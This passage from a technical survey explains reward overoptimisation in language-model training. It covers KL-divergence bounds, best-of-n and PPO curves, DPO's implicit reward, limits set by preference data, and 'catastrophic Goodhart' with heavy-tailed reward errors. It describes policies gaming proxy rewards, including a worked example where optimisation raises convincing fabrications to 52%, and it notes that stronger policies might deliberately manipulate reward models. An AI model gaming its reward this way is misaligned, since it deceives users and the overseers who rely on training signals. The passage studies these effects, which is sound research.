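The limit on the rise in the average then becomes σ√(2K) + cK. The second term is larger than the first once K exceeds 2σ²/c², and from there the limit grows almost in proportion to K. For an exponentially distributed error with standard deviation 1, σ = c = 1. At 4 nats, the limit is 6.8, and the best tilted policy raises the average error by 5.9. For a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation, the maximum rise is 2.8. Mroueh notes that a reference policy with longer reward tails raises the limit on improvement. Longer tails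 in the error likewise leave more room for false gains.

For best-of-n, Mroueh replaces K with the usual formula, log n − (n−1)/n. This is safe because, as Beirami and colleagues showed, the formula never understates the divergence. The average reward of the winner therefore exceeds the reference average by at most

σ√(2(log n − (n−1)/n)).

For n = 1,000, the limit is 3.44σ. If the scores are Gaussian, the winner averages 3.24σ above the mean, so the limit is fairly tight. A million draws raise the limit only to 5.06σ. With sub-gamma scores, the gain can grow in proportion to log n instead of its square root. Because the entropy inequality applies to any quantity, the same formula with σ_X in place of σ limits how much selection can increase the error in the winner's score.

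Mroueh gives another limit for best-of-n when the error always lies between −ε and ε. Selection can change the average error by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies. This limit never exceeds 2ε, however large n is. At n = 64 it is 1.84ε, whereas the square-root limit, with σ_X = ε, is 2.52ε.

Mroueh's other result on proxy rewards concerns exponential tilting. He assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by more as policies move further from the reference, which lets him subtract a term from the ceiling on the true gain. He presents this as an explanation of the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, but it does not prove a decline, because the true reward could still rise while staying below the lower ceiling.

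### Independent Gaussian errors

An error limit can hold while much of the measured improvement is false. Suppose that, under the reference policy, V and X are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so their sum U is Gaussian with variance 2. Tilting by exp(U/β) leaves these variances unchanged, but raises the mean of U by 2/β and the means of V and X by 1/β each. The divergence is K = 1/β².

| β | K (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | Gain from error | Limit on error, √(2K) |
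|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

Cutting the budget from 4 nats to 1 halves both the error in the score and the true gain, so half of the proxy gain is still real. In general, the real share is σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). This doesn't depend on K, so a developer who wants a larger share needs a better reward model. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true reward, only a tenth of the gain is real at any budget.

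The example also favours optimisation, because the true reward never falls, however small β becomes. The error is independent, so it adds noise to the proxy without raising the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones. Overoptimisation requires something else, such as errors that are larger on worse answers or tails longer than a Gaussian's.

### How much of the limit training reaches

For a Gaussian proxy reward, exponential tilting reaches σ_U√(2K) exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the square-root formula is only an upper bound for other distributions, and they estimate the exact optimum from samples. They score answers from the reference policy, reweight them by exp(U/β), and calculate the tilted policy's average reward and KL. About a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough, although small β needed more.

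In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model for Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model for safe responses to harmful prompts, best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to the optimum at every divergence. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short, even after an extensive search over training settings. An inefficient training run weakens the certificate on reward error because it uses more KL for the same proxy gain. This makes σ_X√(2K) larger, so error could explain more of the gain.

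The amount of preference data sets a separate ceiling on the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent Gaussians, the reference policy has no information about them, and the trained policy learns about them only from M comparisons. The true gain is then at most

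σ_V√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget no longer raises the ceiling. Data raises it slowly: with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data ceiling by 37%. The independence assumption is severe, since real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best true gain did grow roughly as the square root of log M.

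### Correlation and small budgets

At small budgets, exponential tilting has a simple effect on the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for any β at which the averages exist,

ΔV = Cov₀(V, exp(U/β)/E₀[exp(U/β)]),

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the reference policy. The second quantity in the covariance is the density ratio of the tilted policy, so the true reward rises if better answers tend to gain probability.

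When β is large compared with the spread of U, the density ratio is approximately 1 + (U − E₀[U])/β. The covariance then becomes Cov₀(U,V)/β, which equals r·σ_U·σ_V/β, where r is the correlation between U and V under the reference policy. In this calculation, σ_U and σ_V are ordinary standard deviations, not sub-Gaussian scales. The divergence is approximately σ_U²/(2β²), so 1/β is about √(2K)/σ_U. Substituting this gives

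ΔV ≈ r·σ_V·√(2K).

*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar expansion for bounded rewards. Near the reference policy, optimising the proxy therefore raises the true reward if the two are positively correlated there and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. If the correlation is zero, the effect depends on the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out. Optimising V directly would give r = 1, so a weak proxy with r = 0.2 still gives a fifth of the best possible improvement. In the Gaussian example, r is 0.71 and the rule is exact at every budget. In the three-reply example, r is −0.97, and the rule predicts a fall of 0.35 in the true reward at β = 1, compared with an actual fall of 0.37.

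*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different method, in which a policy learns to imitate its own successful attempts. If a proxy determines which attempts count as successful, the improvement at each step is proportional to the correlation between how good each action is under the proxy and how good it is under the true reward. This result is exact and does not assume that the change is small.

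Developers can estimate r before any training by sampling several answers per prompt from the reference policy and asking people to judge them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest comparing candidate reward models this way. The correlation must be computed across answers to the same prompt, because a reward model whose scores only reflect how easy each prompt is could correlate well with quality across a whole dataset and still be useless for choosing between answers.

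A high correlation between U and V near the reference policy does not guarantee that increasing U will improve V further away. Suppose a model answers a question with "I don't know" half the time (U = 0, V = 0), correctly 49% of the time (U = 1, V = 1), and with a convincing fabrication 1% of the time (U = 2, V = −2). The correlation between U and V is 0.73, because fabrications are too rare to affect it much.

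| β | K (nats) | Predicted true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.81 | −1.05 |

Tilting first turns non-answers into correct answers, then correct answers into fabrications. At β = 0.25, the model fabricates 52% of the time. Every reward here is bounded, so heavy tails do not cause the fabrications. A correlation can support a guarantee at larger distances if developers limit the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

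*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as tilting or best-of-n becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but the result also requires that the average quality of answers at each proxy score change direction at most once as the score increases. If good and bad answers alternate along the proxy's ranking, the true reward can rise, fall and rise again.

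## How true reward changes as KL divergence grows

A KL budget limits how much the true reward can change, but only experiments can show whether the change is an improvement. In most experiments, the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues were the first to fit curves to this pattern, in 2022.

### Fitting the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used general instructions like those OpenAI trained InstructGPT on. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that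 the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled them to have variance 1.

The fitted curves use d = √KL, which is roughly proportional to the size of the change in the policy when that change is small. The average gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The values of α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains shrink as d grows.

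Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
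| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Both peaks in true reward are broad. At twice the KL divergence where the peak occurs, best-of-n still has 83% of its largest gain and reinforcement learning has 92%, so stopping somewhat late loses little true reward if the formulas hold.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula more weakly, by fitting it to the low-KL part of data they already had and extrapolating. For sub-Gaussian rewards, this formula must also be wrong very close to the reference policy, because its slope in √K becomes infinite there, which the σ√(2K) limit rules out. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or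 needed a third fitted parameter.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true reward. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. A KL value that is safe with one reward model may therefore be well past the peak with another. To find the peak for a new reward model, a developer has to measure true quality at several KL values, because α and β can't be determined from the KL or the proxy reward.

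### KL is a poor yardstick across methods

True reward took far more KL to peak, and then to decline, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models, and their KL ranges show the same contrast. Their best-of-n runs, with n up to 12,500, ended at 8.4 nats, while their PPO curves extended to 150 nats.

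Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own answers, so its KL grows with log n. Each PPO update starts from the result of the last one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified language model, that best-of-n approaches the best policy available within a KL limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO in practice falls well short of that policy. Much of PPO's extra KL therefore comes from changes that do little to raise the reward, not from the objective.

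The size of the KL divergence does not determine how much true reward changes. Suppose a reference policy opens its answers with one of 100 equally good and equally likely greetings, and training makes it always use the same one. The KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, but the answers are no better or worse. If the reference policy instead complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises this to one in ten, the KL divergence is only 0.37 nats.

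When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reached a higher gold peak. They concluded that KL divergence is an inadequate measure for comparing how much optimisation different methods have done.

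The KL at the gold peak was more consistent within one method. When policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were trained against the same proxy, their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies benefit less from training against a fixed reward model. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule about where the peak falls, though, and later experiments with other training methods found that policy size did matter.

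### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward was the same as in an unpenalised run at the same KL, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. This widened the gap between the two, and a better trade-off between proxy reward and KL did not indicate better answers.

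The team warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slowed the growth of KL even in their runs without a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL but may need more training steps.

Later experiments mostly fit the early-stopping account. Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty of β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which reduced performance substantially. They also trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each answer either by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, β = 0.01 prevented overoptimisation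 with no notable loss of performance. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning β raised the gold reward of ordinary PPO, but a method that retrains the reward model as the policy moves still achieved more gold reward for the same KL. Ackermann and colleagues improved the same trade-off by resetting the reference policy. Each improvement came from changing the reward or the course of training, and changing β alone could not match it.

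### Selecting for noise

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward arises because high proxy scores tend to include lucky errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Gao and colleagues proved a version of the earlier result for independent Gaussian errors, showing that on average only a share σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) of the amount by which an answer's proxy score exceeds the average is real. This is also approximately right for independent errors with any distribution if they are all very small.

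Noise of this kind cannot explain the decline in the measured curves, because the true reward would still rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected errors on kinds of answer unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They attribute β mostly to such errors. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise. This is an interpretation of the fits, since no experiment separated the two causes.

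It does lead to a prediction about retraining the reward model. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Retraining adds βd log k but does not reduce the noise in α. Each round also adds less than the one before, since log k rises by 0.69 in the second round and by only 0.29 in the fourth.

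Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions each time. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This resembles the prediction, but their best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so the additional data in later rounds may account for some of the improvement.

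### Training without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still have an implicit reward. Rearranging the tilting formula shows that a policy π is optimal for the reward β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], up to a constant for each prompt. DPO fits this reward to people's choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

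Win rates again rose and then fell as KL grew. With weak KL limits, the models often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, and further training made them worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d (the square root of KL), which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favour either of Gao and colleagues' formulas.

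The size of the policy mattered here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference at the same β and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy may do better partly because its implicit reward is more accurate.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length predicted its log density ratio. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models trained under tighter KL budgets. A crude feature like length can therefore account for much of a policy's change even when the policy stays close to its reference. Correcting for length in training changed the relationship between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline.

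They attribute the decline to how little preference data constrains the policy. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy finds both equally likely. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B compare, so it is lowest whenever they are equal. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each answer 50% and for one that gives each 0.5% and puts the other 99% on an answer C that nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were absent from the preference data.

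### How preference data caps the useful budget

More comparisons should make a reward model safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much safer. Proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

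In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues turned the data ceiling described earlier into a simple law. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

so KL beyond about log M brings no further gain.

In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent. A comparison therefore gives no information about answers outside it, and the policy can only treat every unseen answer as average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so if a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover roughly 2pM relevant answers at most. Even if they identified the best of these exactly, the policy's average gain could not exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The proof follows the same steps as the σ√(2K) limit, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Once the policy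 always gives the best answer that the comparisons can identify, more KL brings no further gain.

With p = 1, log M is about 6.9 nats at 1,000 comparisons and 12.6 nats at 300,000, so multiplying the data by 300 adds only 5.7 nats to the useful budget. Each doubling of the data adds 0.69 nats, the same as doubling n in best-of-n when n is large, so the number of candidates worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The budget is smaller if less of the data is relevant. With p = 0.01, it falls to 2.3 nats at 1,000 comparisons and 8.0 nats at 300,000. For real language models, p is only a rough stand-in for how well preferences generalise between prompts, and developers cannot measure it directly.

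These figures are less precise than they look, because the proof leaves a gap between the gain that is possible and the gain a policy is sure to achieve. To show that large gains are possible, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. If the labels are exact, these comparisons rank all the answers, and the policy can choose the best one that is relevant to the prompt. The results for p = 1 are as follows.

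| Comparisons | log M (nats) | Answers fully ranked | KL of choosing the best | Average gain | Upper limit on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 44 | 3.8 | 2.2σ | 3.9σ |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 774 | 6.7 | 3.2σ | 5.2σ |

With 1,000 comparisons, the ranking scheme gains nothing from a KL budget above 3.8 nats, while the upper limit keeps rising until 7.6 nats. The theory therefore determines the useful budget only to within a factor of two. Some of the gap comes from assuming that all the comparisons are chosen in advance. If each could depend on earlier results, a knockout tournament with 1,000 comparisons would find the best of 1,001 answers, for an average gain of 3.2σ.

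The theory also explains why true reward can level off, but not why it can fall. The proxy in the proof is each answer's average true reward given the comparisons, so the policy's average true reward always equals its average proxy reward. Optimising such a proxy too hard brings no further gain, but it doesn't lower true reward. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, and then a larger KL budget lowers true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model of selection to prove that highly capable optimisation of a fixed, misspecified objective leads to catastrophic outcomes under certain conditions, while limiting capability by the right amount leads to valuable ones.

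### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data, using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total, and trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n and exponential tilting to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

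For each setting, the paper fitted a + b·f(M), with four choices of the function f, to ten proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The table gives the share of variation each fit explained (R²) under exponential tilting. In the noisy runs, a random process flipped about a third of the labels, most often when the two gold scores were close.

| Proxy size | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
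|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter proxy reached 0.989 with exact labels. The best-of-n fits were within about 0.01 of the tilting fits. Across all runs with exact labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

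The experiment gives strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels and almost as well everywhere else. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with exact labels, but did not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy, even with exact labels. Because a and b are free in every fit, the results test the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

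The experiments also leave the advice about KL budgets largely untested. The team measured how high the gold reward peaked, but did not test whether the KL at the peak grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their best-of-n runs stopped at n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats, and log M passes 8 when M is about 3,000. The suggested budget was therefore beyond the range of the experiments for most of the larger datasets.

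The team also increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the gains may reflect more varied prompts as much as more comparisons. Because the test prompts were new, the gain would have been zero if answers were truly independent. The gold scores were not exactly Gaussian either. In the four prompts that the team examined, low scores had a longer tail than high ones.

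### When the gold reward is also a model

All these curves measure quality with another model, which can also be wrong, as one of Gao and colleagues' examples shows. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy selected the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer.

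Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, and that reward models may be correlated with one another. If a proxy and a gold model share a bias, optimisation raises both scores and the bias looks like a real gain on the curve. Human-judged quality could then peak at a smaller KL than the gold reward does. GPT-4's judgements in the DPO experiments have the same weakness. Newer reward models are better but still make many mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that its best models chose correctly 82.4% of the time on one standard test and 73.7% on another.

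Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may break down for stronger policies that can manipulate a reward model deliberately, which they considered their own policies too weak to do.

True reward also rises and then falls when it is measured without a gold model. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when people judged the summaries. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it in grade-school mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. When Ackermann and colleagues used a weak model as the judge in mathematics runs with no penalty, the judge's scores climbed sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early.

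## Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL limit

The σ_X√(2K) limit on reward error holds only if large errors are rare enough under the reference policy. Otherwise, a policy can reach a very large proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from it, while its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues proved this and named it "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

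### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a score X is the probability P(X > x) for large x. A score is light-tailed if this probability eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, so that P(X > x) ≤ C·exp(−cx) for some positive constants C and c. A score is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential:

exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The average E₀[exp(tX)] is finite for some t > 0 if X is light-tailed, and infinite for every t > 0 if X is heavy-tailed. A tail that falls in very large jumps can meet neither definition, but the common distributions all meet one of them. Bounded and Gaussian scores are light-tailed, while power laws and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed. IEEE's *Lightly-tailed distribution* notes that the exponential distribution is at the edge of the light-tailed class. These definitions concern only large positive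 values, so a score can have a light upper tail and a heavy lower one.

### A large gain for almost no divergence

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the error X is always at least 1 and P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. Errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500.

Now consider a policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. Its average error is about 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 1,500 = 16.5. Its KL divergence is

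0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The density ratio for the faulty answers is ten million, but KL divergence uses only its logarithm, about 16, multiplied by 1%. Rarer, larger errors can produce the same average error with even less divergence. The last column of the table shows how much the true reward could change, in either direction, if it is sub-Gaussian with scale 1.

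| Errors above | Reference probability | New probability | Average error | KL (nats) | Largest change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

If the error were Gaussian with the same variance, raising its average by 15 would take at least 150 nats.

The general proof by Kwa and colleagues uses the same construction. Take any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t. Each of these scores is at least t, so the average rises by at least about c when t is large. The KL divergence is at most

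(c/t) × log[1/P(X > t)].

The KL divergence needed per unit of gain is therefore at most −log P(X > t)/t. For a heavy-tailed score, this ratio goes to zero as t grows, because the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The table gives the ratio in nats for four tails.

| t | Gaussian, variance 1 | exp(−t) | exp(−√t) | t⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
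| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

As the errors used to raise the average become rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence needed grows with a Gaussian tail but falls to almost none with either heavy tail. Since c can be any number, a policy exists with an average score above any target M and a KL divergence below any positive ε. The average can even grow while the divergence shrinks. In the example, when t is ten billion, raising the probability of errors above t to t⁻⁰·⁸ instead of c/t adds 150 to the average error, with a KL divergence of about half a millionth of a nat.

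The theorem applies to the proxy reward U whenever U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. If the true reward V is light-tailed, the entropy inequality still limits how far V can rise, and that limit goes to zero with the KL divergence. The proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high while the true reward barely improves. This holds even if V and X are not independent.

Such a policy is also hard to recognise from its answers, because almost all of them are normal. It would be easier to spot in a log of the rewards, where a score above 100,000 stands out.

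Two of the researchers, Thomas and Kwa (2023), presented an earlier version of the idea in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Some readers objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that a policy that ends up no better than its starting point has done no harm. Thomas and Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that a model no better aligned than its base model is a bad outcome for a developer who was relying on the training.

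### From rewards to language models

The argument so far is about changing the probabilities of rewards directly, but training changes the probabilities of tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to token probabilities in two steps.

The construction starts with the distribution over whole answers. It multiplies the probability of every answer whose reward is above t by one constant, and the probability of every other answer by another, so that the total stays at 1. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one then depends only on its reward, so the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of answers equals the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of rewards.

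The new distribution of answers must come from a model that writes one token at a time. Such a model can produce any distribution over texts by giving each next token its conditional probability given the text so far. The average KL divergence per token is even smaller than the KL divergence for the whole answer.

For example, suppose a faulty answer is 50 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of one half. The reference policy then writes the answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Suppose the trained policy writes it once in 10,000.

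| Tokens already matching the faulty answer | Probability of the next matching token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.005% |
| 5 | 50.2% |
| 13 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.5% |

The two policies are nearly identical at the start of an answer and differ sharply only after an opening that both rarely write. The total divergence is again about 0.0024 nats.

The proof relies on the fact that, in text generation, adding a token has a fixed result and the reward depends only on the finished text. Where chance affects the outcome, a policy may be unable to make a lucky outcome more likely. For example, an agent that buys a lottery ticket can't make that ticket more likely to win.

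### No penalty is large enough

Increasing β does not solve the problem. For any β, a policy with average proxy reward above M and KL divergence below ε has a penalised reward above M − βε. Since M can be arbitrarily large and ε arbitrarily small, the penalised reward has no maximum. The tilting formula also fails, because it divides by Z = E₀[exp(U/β)], which is infinite at every β when U is heavy-tailed. A KL budget fails too, because policies within any positive budget can have arbitrarily high proxy reward.

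A real language model has a limited context, so it can produce only a finite number of answers. Its reward therefore has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

If the error has a maximum, an optimal policy exists again, but it can still be useless. Suppose the power-law error above stops at one million, and the true reward is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. Under a KL limit of one nat, the policy with the highest average proxy reward produces errors near the maximum about 2.7% of the time. Its average proxy reward is roughly 27,000. Its average true reward rises by only 0.00004, whereas optimising true reward directly under the same limit would raise it by 1.41. At the optimum, loosening the limit slightly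 raises proxy reward by about 26,000 per nat, and improving the answers can match that rate only for a minute gain in true reward.

### Independent light-tailed errors

The result reverses if V and X are independent and their tails are light enough. Under exponential tilting, the weight on an answer is

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent under the reference policy, their joint probability is also a product. Tilting therefore leaves them independent and changes the distribution of V exactly as training on the true reward with the same β would. The error accounts for some of the KL divergence but does not affect V.

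It remains to show that tilting by exp(V/β) raises V without limit when V has no upper bound. Let c be any level that V exceeds with some probability p under the reference policy. Then E₀[exp(V/β)] is at least p·exp(c/β). The tilted average of V is at least β log E₀[exp(V/β)], because the tilted policy's penalised reward equals that quantity and the penalty cannot be negative. Combining the two gives

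E_π*[V] ≥ c + β log p.

As β goes to zero, the last term vanishes, so the average true reward eventually passes any level below c. Since c can be as large as we like, the average grows without bound.

This proof needs E₀[exp(V/β)] and E₀[exp(X/β)] to be finite for every β. Kwa and colleagues state their theorem for all light-tailed V and X, but light tails guarantee that these averages are finite only when β is large enough. For example, if X has the exponential tail P(X > x) = exp(−x), then E₀[exp(X/β)] is infinite for every β ≤ 1. If V is an independent Gaussian with variance 1, tilting at β = 1.01 raises the average true reward by 0.99 and the average error from 1 to 101. A larger KL budget would bring β closer to 1 and raise the average error further, but the gain in average true reward would never exceed 1.

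### Selecting everything above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also study a cruder form of optimisation, which keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward U is at least t. It resembles best-of-n, which usually picks an output from roughly the top 1/n. The KL divergence of this selection is −log P(U ≥ t), so it grows without limit as t rises. They examine whether true reward improves at these large divergences, whereas the policies above failed at tiny ones.

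If V and X are independent, heavy-tailed error makes all the improvement disappear in the limit: the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to its value under the reference policy. The theorem needs three conditions:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent draws is very large, one of the draws almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
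- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, meaning that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. With the power-law error and a threshold of 1,000, an output with V = 2 needs an error above 998, and one with V = −2 needs an error above 1,002. The first is only 1.2% more likely than the second, so passing the threshold is hardly any evidence of quality. With Gaussian error of variance 1 and a threshold of 10, the output with V = 2 is more than 10¹⁷ times as likely to pass as the one with V = −2.

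The next table compares the results of keeping the same share of outputs under two kinds of error, both with variance 0.75. The true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Share kept | KL (nats) | Average V, power-law error | Average V, Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|
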